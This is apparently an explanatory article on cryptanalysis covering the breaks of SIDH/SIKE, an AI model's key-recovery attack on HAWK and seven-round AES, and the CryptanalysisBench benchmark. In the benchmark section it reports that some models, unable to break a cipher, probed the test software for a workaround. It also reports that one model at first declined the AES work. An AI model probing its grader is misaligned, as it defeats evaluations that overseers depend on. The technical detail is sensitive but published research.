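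Such a curve is hard to find. Only about p/12 of the p² possible curves are supersingular, so picking curves at random and testing them is infeasible. In practice, one starts from a special curve and takes a random walk. Whoever takes the walk knows the route, and Castryck and Decru showed that anyone who knows the route can still run the attack. SIKE would have needed either several parties to create the curve together, so that none of them knew the whole route, or Alice to publish a new starting curve with each key. For a curve with no known route, Castryck and Decru expected their method to lower the security of some parameters but not to become practical. Pope wrote on August 8 that it was still an open research question whether the attack needed all of its conditions.

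The next paper appeared the same day. Maino and Martindale (2022), working mostly independently, presented an attack that needed no knowledge of the starting curve's endomorphisms. They looked for a c that happened to have only manageable prime factors, and increased their chances by guessing part of Bob's walk and adjusting the power of two. For the parameters of $IKEp217, for instance, Maino and colleagues give

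$$2^{108}-3^{60}=5\cdot 7\cdot 13^3\cdot 43^2\cdot 73\cdot 151\cdot 241\cdot 269\cdot 577\cdot 613\cdot 28111\cdot 321193.$$

To use this number, an attacker has to guess seven of Bob's 67 steps, which takes at most 3^7 = 2,187 attempts. The slowest part is computing the isogeny of degree 321,193, but the attacker does this only once for each starting curve and can reuse the result against every key.

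Their method also makes step-by-step testing largely unnecessary. The dual of the secret isogeny is one of the four entries of the matrix F. Once the attacker has computed F, they can evaluate it at (0, S) to get the dual's value at S, and a few such values reveal the secret.

An improvement from De Feo made the attack time for an arbitrary starting curve *subexponential*, meaning that it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than the time for a search. The researchers ran their code only on primes of 34 and 64 bits, so their conclusion about full-size keys rested on analysis. A designer could still have hoped that a random curve and longer keys would keep the scheme secure.

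### Four squares

Robert, in *Breaking SIDH in Polynomial Time*, removed that possibility on August 11, twelve days after the first attack. His idea was to obtain the auxiliary isogeny from a fact about ordinary whole numbers. On any elliptic curve, multiplying points by a whole number k is an isogeny of degree k², so a single curve provides square degrees without any special property. Four copies of the curve provide much more. If c = a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄², the matrix

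$$M=\begin{pmatrix}a_1&-a_2&-a_3&-a_4\\ a_2&a_1&a_4&-a_3\\ a_3&-a_4&a_1&a_2\\ a_4&a_3&-a_2&a_1\end{pmatrix}$$

acts on lists of four points, and multiplying M by its transpose gives c on the diagonal and zero everywhere else. M can therefore take the place of γ. Every positive whole number is a sum of four squares, so this works for every c.

For example, if m = 4 and n = 2, then c = 2⁴ − 3² = 7. The map 2i does not help here because 7 is not of the form u² + 4v². But 7 = 2² + 1² + 1² + 1², and the matrix for these four numbers only adds, subtracts and doubles points, which is possible on any curve, including a random one.

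The rest of the construction is the same, except that four copies of E₀ and four of E_B replace the single curves, so the isogeny F acts on an eight-dimensional object. Robert proved that the attack runs in polynomial time for any starting curve, without the unproved hypotheses that the earlier versions needed. He did not recommend using it in practice, because the standard way of describing a point in eight dimensions takes 2^16 coordinates, and even the economical way takes 2^8. He also described a four-dimensional version that needs far fewer coordinates but relies on a plausible hypothesis about how quickly a search for suitable numbers succeeds.

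Dartois (2024) implemented the four-dimensional approach in *Fast computation of 2-isogenies*. His program recovers keys for all of SIKE's parameter sets within a few seconds on a laptop, even when nobody knows the endomorphisms of the starting curve. The special curve had made the first attack easier to find and program, but SIKE would have been just as broken without that curve.

By the transfer test, SIDH had a problem-level flaw, because finding a secret isogeny from its effect on the published points is easy. Robert emphasized that the attacks do not solve the general isogeny problem, in which the attacker gets no such points. Someone who regards the general problem as the underlying one would call the flaw scheme-level, since the points published in SIDH made its instances easy. On either view, a better implementation or a different curve could not have repaired SIKE.

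### Isogeny schemes that publish no extra points

The attacks extend to other schemes that reveal the effect of a secret isogeny on enough points, including B-SIDH and Séta, according to Maino and colleagues. The attacks do not apply to the key exchange CSIDH or the signature schemes CSI-FiSh and SQIsign, which do not reveal this information.

Some designers tried to repair SIDH by disguising the points. M-SIDH and FESTA multiply them by secret numbers before publishing them. Cryptographers have since found a polynomial-time attack on M-SIDH for certain special curves, so the choice of curve matters for M-SIDH, although it turned out not to matter for SIDH.

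Robert wrote in 2023 that, to the best of his knowledge, the general problem of finding an isogeny between two supersingular curves remained exponentially hard, even for quantum computers, as long as the attacker has no further information about the curves. Dartois made a similar distinction in January 2025 in *Ideal to isogeny translations*. An isogeny between two curves can be found in polynomial time if all the endomorphisms of both are known, but the task becomes hard if those of either curve are unknown. SQIsign relies on this difference. The signer knows the endomorphisms of a public curve and can compute isogenies that a forger cannot.

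Kani's theorem has also become useful to designers. SQIsignHD, a variant of SQIsign, is a working signature scheme that uses the same kind of higher-dimensional isogenies used to break SIDH.

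## HAWK-256 and seven-round AES, attacked by an AI model

SQIsign, one of the isogeny schemes that the attacks on SIKE did not break, is a candidate in another NIST competition, for additional digital signatures that quantum computers cannot forge. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists it among the schemes remaining in May 2026, along with HAWK. HAWK signs quickly, needs only simple arithmetic and produces 555-byte signatures. NIST wanted a better understanding of the "relatively novel security assumptions" behind both schemes, as quoted in the mailing-list thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

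Eleven weeks later, HAWK was out of the competition. On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced two attacks that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had largely worked out. The first recovers HAWK private keys and runs from start to finish on a small version of the scheme. The second is a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, but nobody could carry it out in practice.

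### A simple lattice in disguise

A *basis* of a lattice is a set of vectors whose whole-number combinations reach every point of the lattice. The simplest lattice in two dimensions, Z², consists of all points with whole-number coordinates. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are a basis, but so are b₁ = (2, 1) and b₂ = (1, 1), because b₁ − b₂ = (1, 0) and 2b₂ − b₁ = (0, 1).

A HAWK private key is a basis B of a simple lattice like this one, in many more dimensions. The public key Q contains only the inner products of the basis vectors, which give their lengths and the angles between them. In the two-dimensional example,

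$$B=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=B^{T}B=\begin{pmatrix}5&3\\3&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 5 and the 2 are the squared lengths of b₁ and b₂, and the 3 is their inner product. To forge signatures, an attacker needs a whole-number matrix B′ with B′ᵀB′ = Q. Finding one is a case of the *lattice isomorphism problem*, the task of finding a rotation that turns one lattice into another of the same shape.

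Finding the shortest vectors is easy in two dimensions. The squared length of xb₁ + yb₂ is 5x² + 6xy + 2y², and a little trial and error shows that this equals 1 for (x, y) = (1, −1) and (−1, 2). These give the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the standard basis of the integer grid. Nobody knows an efficient way to find such short vectors in a thousand dimensions.

HAWK hashes each message to a target, and a valid signature is a lattice point close to half of that target. To find one, the signer uses the private key B to convert the target to ordinary coordinates, where rounding is easy, and picks a nearby whole number for each. The choice is partly random so that the signatures do not reveal B. Anyone can then check the distance with Q.

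HAWK-512 works in 1,024 dimensions, where an ordinary basis would take more than a million numbers to write down. HAWK instead uses a 2 × 2 matrix of polynomials, each with n = 512 coefficients, multiplied under the rule that xⁿ = −1. This takes only 2,048 numbers and makes HAWK fast. Cryptographers call the structured version of the problem *module-LIP*.

### What an extra symmetry is worth

An *automorphism* of a lattice is a map from the lattice to itself that preserves all distances. Z² has eight, which swap the coordinates, change their signs or do both. Someone who knows B can write all eight in terms of b₁ and b₂, but someone who knows only Q usually cannot.

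HAWK's structure does reveal a few of them. Anyone can multiply a point's polynomials by x, for example. In 2024 other researchers found a second kind, which in two dimensions is a quarter turn. That discovery broke an auxiliary assumption in HAWK's security argument, and the designers reworded it to allow for the second kind.

In 2025, van Gent and Pulles proved in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* that any further automorphism would be much more damaging. Suppose an attacker learns how to express the swap of coordinates in terms of b₁ and b₂. The swap leaves the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on in place, and the attacker can find the line through them by solving linear equations. The attacker then searches for a short vector in one dimension instead of two and finds (1, 1). The quarter turn, which anyone can compute from Q, takes (1, 1) to (1, −1). These two vectors add up to (2,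 0), and half of that is (1, 0), one of the vectors that remove the disguise.

Similarly, an extra automorphism of HAWK's lattice would confine the search to at most half the dimensions. Since the work grows exponentially with the dimension, this would roughly halve the number of bits of security.

Van Gent and Pulles wrote that their theorem did not affect HAWK, because nobody knew how to compute an extra automorphism from a public key. They took the theorem as evidence that computing one is hard, but conceded that HAWK's problem might be easier than people assumed.

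### Computing the symmetry from a public key

The symmetry that Mythos Preview used, τ, replaces x by −x. With n = 4, it turns 3 + 2x + 5x² + x³ into 3 − 2x + 5x² − x³. It is compatible with the rule xⁿ = −1 because n is even, and in ordinary coordinates it only changes the sign of every second coordinate, so it is plainly an automorphism. In the disguised coordinates it becomes z ↦ Vτ(z), where V = B⁻¹τ(B). An attacker can't use this formula to compute V because it contains the private key.

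Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, the technical paper on the attack, show how to avoid it. V satisfies two equations in which the only other quantity is the public key:

$$V\,\tau(V)=I,\qquad V^{*}Q\,V=\tau(Q).$$

I is the identity matrix, and the star means transposing a matrix and replacing x by 1/x. Both equations multiply unknowns together, which normally makes a system hard to solve, but these can be rewritten as linear equations because HAWK's matrices have determinant 1. Inverting a 2 × 2 matrix with determinant 1 only rearranges its entries and changes two signs. In the first equation, τ(V) is the inverse of V, so that equation is linear. Using this, the second becomes QV = τ(V)*τ(Q), which is also linear.

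A computer can quickly find all whole-number solutions of linear equations. Here the solutions form a lattice with n dimensions, half as many as the original, and V is one of its shortest vectors. Straznickas and Weis proved that this lattice always has nearly the same regular shape as Zⁿ. Léo Ducas, a co-designer of HAWK, had already devised a method that finds the shortest vectors of such lattices using exact searches in about half as many dimensions. For HAWK-512, the hardest search therefore has 257 dimensions. Ducas's method alone had not been a threat, because on the original lattice it needs a search in 513 dimensions, more than the 452 the designers had already allowed for.

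The new lattice has n + 2 shortest vectors, and only V and −V lead to the key. The attacker can recognize them by which entries are odd. Since τ only changes signs, which doesn't affect whether a number is odd or even, τ(B) has odd entries in the same places as B, and V must have them in the same places as the identity matrix. In the last step, which follows van Gent and Pulles, the attacker finds the points that the symmetry leaves in place and searches them for short vectors, which form a working private key.

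Saarinen (2026) pointed out in an August talk, *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, that HAWK's designers knew most of these ingredients well. Van Gent thought in retrospect that only one modest step had been missing, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*.

### Sixty hours of work and a forged signature

According to Anthropic, the model took about 60 hours to find, develop and check the attack, which cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, a second found a way to make it work, and the two agreed after exchanging messages. The human operator had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. The operator mostly gave advice on keeping track of ideas and choosing software.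 Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, and they reviewed it before publication.

Straznickas and Weis tested the program on HAWK-256, a smaller version of HAWK that its designers had published as a target for attacks. HAWK's official software generated two key pairs, and the program received the public keys. Every attempt succeeded. According to The Hacker News (2026), the expected time was three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores.

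The program checks its result by signing a message with the recovered key and verifying the signature with the official software under the original public key. The recovered key differs from the owner's because many matrices B′ fit the same Q. Two runs on one public key produced two different private keys, and both signed successfully. Anthropic released the program, which can also generate new HAWK-256 keys and attack them. The Hacker News found no independent rerun when it looked, but HAWK's designers confirmed the attack's effect.

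This meets most of the transfer test. The keys were fresh and honestly generated, the official software was independent of the attackers, and the program used only what a real attacker would have. The success came from a more efficient attack, not more computing power. Anthropic puts the work for HAWK-256 at 2^38 steps, down from 2^64, and even the paper's most cautious comparison has the new attack doing four million times less work. At that ratio, the old attack would have taken about 170,000 core-years instead of 355 core-hours.

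### From HAWK-256 to the proposed sizes

HAWK-256 was never meant for real use, so the attack could in principle have worked only because the instance was small. The proposed sizes were HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, and Straznickas and Weis did not try to break either. Their evidence that the attack extends to these sizes is a proof that the method works whenever n is a power of two. Their program also behaved as expected at each size they tried. Running times rose from under a second at n = 16 to 8.6 minutes at n = 128 on one core, and the n = 256 attack took a few hours on a large server.

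The paper estimates the cost in gates, elementary operations on single bits:

| | HAWK-256 | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the original lattice | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Hardest search, old attack | 211 | 452 | 940 |
| Hardest search, new attack | 129 | 257 | 513 |
| Gates per search, old attack | 2^74 | 2^141 | 2^278 |
| Gates per search, new attack | 2^52 | 2^86 | 2^158 |
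| Total gates, old attack | – | 2^150 | 2^288 |
| Total gates, new attack | – | 2^108 | 2^182 |

(Anthropic's 2^64 and 2^38 for HAWK-256 count larger steps, so they are not comparable with the figures for gates.)

The new totals are well above the square roots of the old ones, although Anthropic describes the key strength as cut in half. They are upper limits from the proof, which allows for up to four million separate searches on a HAWK-512 key. In practice, one large search was enough to find the symmetry for HAWK-256. Estimating the work with the designers' own rules of thumb instead lowers the totals to about 2^81 and 2^146, close to half the original number of bits.

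The same steps would therefore recover full-size keys, but the attack's running time is still exponential. A single search takes 17 billion times as much computation for HAWK-512 as for HAWK-256. Scaling up the 355 core-hours spent on HAWK-256 by that factor gives 700 million core-years, and more optimistic rules of thumb give about 40 million. Factoring RSA-250 took 2,700 core-years. The attack on SIKE ran in polynomial time, so its running time grew far more slowly with key size.

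An attack that nobody can run still matters when people choose a standard, because they select key sizes with a margin against future computers and better methods. This attack removed 42 bits of HAWK-512's margin. Users could have restored it by moving to HAWK-1024, whose new estimates are 2^146 to 2^182, a range that includes the 2^150 once claimed for HAWK-512. But that would have meant larger keys and signatures, and small size and speed were the reasons to choose HAWK.

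HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme on July 29. According to The Hacker News, they confirmed that the attack roughly halves the size of the hardest search, and said that doubling the parameters or using larger matrices would make HAWK uncompetitive. NIST now lists HAWK as withdrawn in *Round 3 Additional Signatures*.

Human researchers submitted a different attack soon afterward, on July 30. *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026) builds on earlier work with quaternions, a four-dimensional number system. It reduces the hardest search for HAWK-512 to 385 dimensions, which is weaker than Anthropic's 257 but better than the designers' 452. A second weakness, found by a different method, makes it even less likely that the flaw lay in one program or one reduced key size.

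### How narrowly to state the problem

Ducas told Leiden University that HAWK was not completely broken. In his view, the specific design was less secure than its designers had hoped, but the underlying mathematics had not failed. The designers had deliberately pushed for efficiency and gone "one step too far" compared with the methods NIST has already standardized.

One can also argue that the flaw is in the mathematical problem itself. *Summary of the HAWK attack*, which Claude generated and Matthew Green posted with a warning about possible errors, points out that recovering a HAWK key and solving HAWK's lattice problem are the same task. The attack solves correctly generated instances of that problem faster than previously thought possible, without relying on a bug or a careless signing procedure.

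The two descriptions are compatible because they refer to problems of different breadth. The narrowest problem is module-LIP restricted to 2 × 2 matrices, the simple lattice, and polynomials with xⁿ = −1, where n is a power of two. The attack solves it with roughly the square root of the expected work.

Changing the polynomials can remove the symmetry. HAWK's rule implies that x^m = 1 for m = 2n, so we can look for symmetries that replace x by some power x^a. Doing this twice has to bring back x, so a² must leave remainder 1 when divided by m. For m = 16, this works for a = 1, 7, 9 and 15. The first changes nothing, and 15 gives complex conjugation, which earlier attacks had already tried to exploit. The value 9 gives τ, because x⁹ = x⁸ · x = −x. For m = 17, only 1 and 16 work, so there is no counterpart of τ and the attack cannot start. Straznickas and Weis proved that the same is true whenever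 m is a power of an odd prime or twice such a power. They estimate that a related attack using complex conjugation would still reduce the hardest search to about 72 percent of its former size, so such a change would not have restored all of HAWK's security.

As far as anyone knows, the broadest version, the lattice isomorphism problem for arbitrary lattices, is as hard as before. The attack also does not affect Falcon, a related signature scheme that NIST is standardizing, or lattice cryptography in general.

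Even the narrow problem may still be hard in the formal sense, since an exponential-time attack does not contradict that. But the estimate of how quickly the exponent grows was wrong. That estimate determines the key sizes, so it mattered more to HAWK's users than formal hardness did.

There had been reasons to distrust such a narrow problem. Pulles noted in a talk that HAWK had "dodged two bullets". Researchers had found efficient attacks on module-LIP when a single polynomial replaces the 2 × 2 matrix, and also for a class of number systems that doesn't include HAWK's. HAWK relied on a case that neither attack covered and nobody had solved. Saarinen observed that over the years HAWK's proofs had become more rigorous while the problem they relied on became more specific. In its report on the second round, NIST had encouraged further analysis of this case.

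### Seven of AES's ten rounds

AES-128 encrypts data in 16-byte blocks with a 128-bit key, putting each block through ten nearly identical rounds. Each round replaces every byte according to a fixed table, rearranges and mixes the bytes, and combines the result with material from the key. One round is easy to undo, so the cipher's strength comes from repetition.

Cryptographers have studied AES for more than 25 years without finding a practical attack on all ten rounds. Since a failed attack reveals little about how close it came, they remove rounds until an attack works. If the best attacks reach seven rounds, the full cipher has a margin of three rounds, and an attack on eight or nine would be an early warning. Techniques developed on shorter versions may also lead to attacks on longer ones.

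An attack on seven rounds of AES does not automatically extend to ten. The different sizes of HAWK share the symmetry τ, and one proof covers them all. In AES, however, each added round further scrambles the patterns that an attack depends on, so an attacker has to find a way through it. Anthropic has not found one and says that the full cipher is unaffected.

The attack is a meet-in-the-middle attack, which uses extra memory to save time, as did the search that solved the smaller SIKE challenge. The attacker computes a large table of possible intermediate states in advance, then works inward from observed data and looks for a match. In the best earlier version, the attacker had to repeat the table search for all 256 possible values of an unknown byte. Mythos Preview devised a way of labeling the states, which it called the Möbius Bridge, that gives the same label whatever the byte is, so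 the attacker needs only one search.

The name refers to transformations built from addition, multiplication and inversion (replacing a number by 1 divided by it). Inversion, in a number system with 256 elements, is also the core of AES's replacement table. Mathematicians have long known quantities that such transformations leave unchanged. The classic one is the cross-ratio of four numbers,

$$\frac{(a-c)(b-d)}{(a-d)(b-c)}.$$

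The cross-ratio of 1, 2, 3 and 5 is 6/4, or 1.5. Adding 1 to each number and inverting the results gives 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/6, whose cross-ratio is also 1.5. Adding any other number before inverting would give the same cross-ratio, so someone can use it as a label without knowing which number was added.

The new label takes longer to compute, but Mythos Preview found other savings. Anthropic estimates that the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor, depending on the measure of running time. The analysis *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) puts the gain at only 2.1 to 2.7 bits, or a factor of about 4 to 6.5, after balancing computing time against memory and data.

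The attack is impractical on either figure because it requires about 2^105 *chosen plaintexts*, blocks that the attacker selects and gets the key's owner to encrypt. An owner who encrypted a billion blocks per second would need about 10^15 years to encrypt them all.

### Checking an attack that nobody can run

Mythos Preview at first declined to work on AES, on the grounds that nothing easy was left to find in the most-studied block cipher. A researcher sent a few messages urging it to look for new ideas and not to switch to a different cipher. Three days after the researcher suggested seven rounds, the model had found the Möbius Bridge, and it spent a few more days refining the attack. The computing again cost about $100,000.

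Confirming the attack on seven-round AES took longer than finding it. Two researchers at Anthropic, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. A skeptic can check the HAWK result by verifying a signature, without following the proof, but the AES attack requires 2^105 encryptions, which is too many to run, so there is no comparable output to check.

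Anthropic's evidence for the AES attack therefore consists of separate tests and a calculation. Its program recovers complete keys from a miniature cipher that resembles AES and has a 24-bit key. This shows that the steps fit together, but it is little evidence of their speed, because a laptop could find such a key by trying all 16.8 million possibilities. For real seven-round AES, separate programs in three languages build individual table entries and test individual candidates. Anthropic measured how much computation these operations take and used that to calculate the total for the full attack. An error in that calculation could change the factor of 200 to 800 even if every component works.

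Another attack on HAWK that summer showed how such reasoning can fail. In June, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described a method that would recover keys in polynomial time, which would have been far worse for the scheme than Anthropic's attack. The method depended on four unproved hypotheses about numbers, and Nelson and colleagues said they did not claim a break because they had not tested the hypotheses by experiment.

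Saarinen did so with the help of AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and programmed much of the method within two days. The method makes random attempts until one succeeds, and the paper predicted that the number of attempts would grow roughly as n³, or eightfold each time n doubles. At n = 8, 17 of 2,467 attempts succeeded. At n = 16, none of 51 did, which proves little, since 51 attempts would all fail about 70 percent of the time even at the n = 8 success rate. The decisive evidence was that the number of ideal classes in a certain number system, which governs the chance of success, rose from 242 to 87,330, a factor of 361. Saarinen traced the error to the fourth hypothesis. Cong Ling of Imperial College London, one of the paper's authors, acknowledged on NIST's forum that colleagues had shown that a hypothesis was invalid.

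A reduced-round attack can be easy to check if it is fast enough. Mythos Preview also attacked a 13-round version of LEA, a cipher for small devices that normally has 24 rounds. The best earlier attack on that version needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 steps. The new one uses fewer than 2^30 encrypted plaintexts and finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic's researchers can pick a random key and watch the program recover it. They trust this result much more than the AES result, although they had not yet worked out why some keys are harder to recover than others.

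## CryptanalysisBench and the sorting of breaks made by AI models

Two researchers needed nearly a month to check Anthropic's attack on seven-round AES. An AI model can attack every entry in a cryptographic competition in less time, and someone then has to find out what each successful attack exploits. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) sorts successful attacks in this way for a collection of 191 tasks. It was released on July 20, 2026, eight days before the HAWK announcement, according to The Hacker News.

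Researchers from ETH Zurich, three other universities and Anthropic built the benchmark. Anthropic had already used its models to find weaknesses in several major cryptographic libraries, but those were all programming errors. The benchmark was meant to measure whether models can also break the algorithms themselves.

### How a model wins a task

Most of the schemes are entries from four NIST competitions, for block ciphers, hash functions, encryption on small devices and quantum-resistant cryptography. They fall into two tiers:

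- Tier 1 has 49 schemes with known attacks that finish in a practical amount of time. SIKE is one of them.
- Tier 2 has 142 schemes for which the researchers found no such attack, apart from four whose known attacks were too slow for Tier 1. Models attack these schemes at full strength and in up to three weakened versions.

Seven ciphers in Tier 2, including AES, also form a challenge set. The model is given a version of each with fewer rounds, for which cryptographers have published attacks that are too slow to run. The AES version has seven rounds.

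The model receives the scheme's source code and picks a *security game*, a contest with an exact winning condition, such as recovering a secret key or finding two messages with the same hash. It then writes a program that wins the game without further help.

The model works inside a container, an isolated software environment. A second container generates the keys, holds all the secrets and answers only the requests that the game allows. When some models could not break a cipher, they spent their remaining time probing this test software for a workaround.

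The benchmark grades an attack by running the submitted program in new games with new keys. This automates two checks of the transfer test, that the attack works with fresh randomness and that it doesn't rely on leaks. The model had two hours to develop its attack, and the finished program had another two hours to run. The model was allowed to use the internet to install software but not to look up the scheme, and the researchers later searched the logs for violations.

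### Seventeen wins out of twenty

A single success is convincing when the task is to recover a 128-bit key, because nobody guesses such a key by luck. But some games have only two possible answers. In a standard test of encryption, the attacker submits two messages, receives an encryption of one of them and has to say which it was. A random guess is right half the time, so a single success means even less than it did for the 15-bit key in the Q-Day contest.

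Fluri and colleagues therefore run 20 independent games and require at least 17 wins. There are 2^20 equally likely sequences of wins and losses for a program that guesses at random, and the number with 17 or more wins is a sum of binomial coefficients. The chance of passing by luck is

$$\frac{\binom{20}{17}+\binom{20}{18}+\binom{20}{19}+\binom{20}{20}}{2^{20}}=\frac{1140+190+20+1}{1{,}048{,}576}=\frac{1351}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx 0.13\%.$$

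CryptanalysisBench ran every task twice and counted a scheme as broken if either run succeeded, so a model that guessed both times would have about a 0.26 percent chance of being credited with a break.

The rule often rejects weak but real attacks. A program that identifies the right message 90 percent of the time passes in 87 percent of cases, but one that is right 75 percent of the time passes in 23 percent. Under the formal definition, the 75 percent attack is a complete break, because a secure scheme allows only a negligible advantage over guessing. More games would distinguish such attacks from luck, but the work of grading would grow in proportion.

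### The scores before sorting

The benchmark's researchers tested five models. They could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5, because the safeguards in those models blocked the tasks.

| Model | Tier 1 schemes broken | Tier 2, any version | Tier 2, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 10 |
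| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 12 |

These totals mix very different findings. Fluri and colleagues read the models' work logs, known as traces, to establish what each attack exploited, and sorted the Tier 2 results into four classes:

- A *design flaw* is a weakness in the scheme as its designers specified it.
- An *underspecified design* leaves out a detail that matters for security, so that a programmer can follow the specification faithfully and still produce an insecure program.
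- An *implementation bug* is code that contradicts a clear specification.
- A *scaling artifact* is a weakness that only the shrunken version has.

A design flaw is scheme-level, and bugs and scaling artifacts are artifact-level. An underspecified design is harder to classify, because some correct implementations of it are secure and others are not.

In Tier 1, about 78 percent of each model's breaks exploited the design (33 of 42 for Mythos 5), and the rest exploited bugs. Bugs made up a larger share at full strength in Tier 2, where the five models together broke 14 schemes. Ten of these had bugs in the code, two had gaps in the specification, and two had design flaws.

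This contrast mainly reflects how the researchers chose the schemes. Tier 1 contains schemes that people had already broken, so nearly all of them have a flaw to find. Tier 2 contains the remaining schemes, some of which may have no practical attack. If sound designs and careless code are both common, most successful attacks will be on the code, however skilled the attacker is.

### Flaws in the design

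The most common design flaw in Tier 1 concerns *authentication tags*, short codes that show nobody has altered a message. Many schemes compute a tag over the encrypted message and some unencrypted data, such as an address. If the scheme joins the two without marking where one ends, the address "AB" with the message "C" gets the same tag as the address "A" with the message "BC". An attacker who has seen the tag for one pair can then attach it to the other, whatever the key.

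SpoC, an encryption scheme for small devices from a NIST competition, had a previously unknown flaw. SpoC loads its key into an internal state together with a *nonce*, a number meant to be used only once, and then scrambles the state with a public permutation. Anyone can run the permutation backwards, so the key is safe only as long as nobody sees the whole state.

The 128-bit version of SpoC skips its initial scrambling when there is no message and no accompanying data. The attacker asks for two encryptions with nonces of their choice, one of an empty message and one of a single block. The replies reveal the whole state after just one scrambling, and the attacker runs the permutation backwards to get the key.

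In a toy version small enough to work by hand, the state is a two-digit number, with the nonce as its first digit and the key as its second. The permutation multiplies the state by 7 and keeps the last two digits. With nonce 4 and key 6, the state 46 becomes 22, because 46 × 7 = 322. If the attacker learns the first digit of 22 from one reply and the second from another, they can undo the multiplication by multiplying 22 by 43, because 7 × 43 = 301, which ends in 01. The result is 946, and its last two digits are the original state, 46, so the key is 6.

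Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found the attack on SpoC, using the same two requests. Earlier published attacks either worked only on versions with a weaker permutation or needed a lot of data to attack the 64-bit version. The new attack doesn't depend on how well the permutation scrambles, so a stronger permutation would not stop it.

### A mistaken proof

The other full-strength design flaw was in KINDI, a method for agreeing on a secret key. Only Mythos 5 found it, and its attack exposed an error in the security proof that KINDI's designers had published.

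In schemes of this kind, an attacker can send slightly altered ciphertexts and watch how the recipient reacts. As a toy example, suppose the recipient decrypts a number by subtracting a secret s and rounding the result to the nearest ten. If s is 3, the ciphertext 43 decrypts to 40. The attacker sends 44, 45, 46 and 47, which still decrypt to 40, and then 48, which decrypts to 50. The result changes from 40 to 50 when the ciphertext minus s reaches 45, so s must be 48 − 45 = 3.

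The standard defense is the Fujisaki–Okamoto transformation. After decrypting, the recipient re-encrypts the result and rejects the received ciphertext unless the new one matches it exactly. The recipient would then reject 44, 45, 46, 47 and 48, and the attacker would learn nothing.

KINDI's designers left out this step to make decryption faster. They justified this with a lemma that only one ciphertext can decrypt to any given key. The lemma is false, because a slightly altered ciphertext can decrypt to the same key. Mythos 5's attack exploits this to recover the recipient's secret key. The code did what the designers intended, so another team following the specification would have reproduced the flaw.

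AI models have found similar mistakes in other published schemes. Olejnik's *AI grinding* describes one in a commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. To verify a commitment, the scheme multiplies both sides of an equation by a number that the sender supplies. The designers forgot to exclude zero, which reduces the equation to 0 = 0 and lets the sender open the envelope to reveal any message.

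*AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) reports failures in eight published constructions, including this one, and locates each failure "one level above its supporting assumption". The argument connecting a mathematical problem to a scheme can be wrong even if the problem is still hard. Naskrecki also pairs every attack with a control meant to distinguish the claimed flaw from other explanations, much as Gidney recommended for quantum experiments.

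In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer JP Aumasson predicts that language models will find more errors in security proofs and in estimates of how much work an attack needs.

### Gaps in the specification

All five models broke LIMA, a quantum-resistant scheme based on the lattice problem Ring-LWE, without having to solve that problem. A LIMA ciphertext is a list of remainders modulo a fixed number. The specification defines how to write the remainders as bytes and defines decoding as the reverse, but it does not require the recipient to reject numbers too large to be remainders.

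Suppose the remainders are modulo 97 and the program writes each with two digits. The remainder 2 should appear as 02, but 99 also leaves remainder 2 when divided by 97. The strictest security game lets the attacker request the decryption of any ciphertext except the one they have to break. Replacing 02 with 99 produces a different ciphertext, so the attacker can request its decryption and get the same secret. The altered ciphertext also passes the Fujisaki–Okamoto check if the program compares the remainders rather than their digits.

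DAGS, another quantum-resistant scheme, needs three independent random functions. Its specification uses a single hash function for all three and doesn't require a different label at the start of each function's input. An implementation can follow the specification exactly and still derive related values from one seed where the design needs unrelated ones, causing the leak the design was supposed to prevent.

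Both gaps are easy to close by adding a sentence to the specification. Fluri and colleagues count such gaps as weaknesses of the scheme, although one could argue that the models only broke careless programs. Their judgment seems fair for a proposed standard, because many programmers will implement it without knowing why each step is there, and they have no reason to add a check that the specification doesn't mention.

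### Bugs in the reference code

Designers who enter a NIST competition submit a *reference implementation*, a program that shows how their scheme works. The models broke ten full-strength schemes by exploiting errors in these programs.

One of the ten was EMBLEM, whose keys hide a secret by multiplying it by a large public matrix of random numbers and adding small errors. In EMBLEM's code, a routine returned a value the programmer had never set, which turned the whole matrix into zeros. Multiplying by zero removes the secret and leaves only the errors, which are too small to protect anything.

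The program for the hash function Twister had a simpler bug. When it moved from one block of the message to the next, it confused bits with longer units called words, so it skipped parts of the message. Similarly, a program that reads only the first, second and fourth letters of its input would give COLD and COAD the same hash. The model had found a real collision for the program, but the collision doesn't apply to Twister's design, which reads every block.

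The Chinese AI company MiniMax, which tested an unreleased model on Tier 2 in November 2026, reports that the official code of the signature scheme DRS used the operator & where it should have used &&. The && operator checks whether both inputs are nonzero, so 1 && 2 is true. The & operator compares binary digits, and 1 and 2, written as 01 and 10, have no 1 in the same position, so 1 & 2 is zero. This one-character error let the model get past the verification checks and forge signatures in under a second using only the public key. Earlier reviewers of DRS had not reported the error.

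### Weaknesses introduced by shrinking

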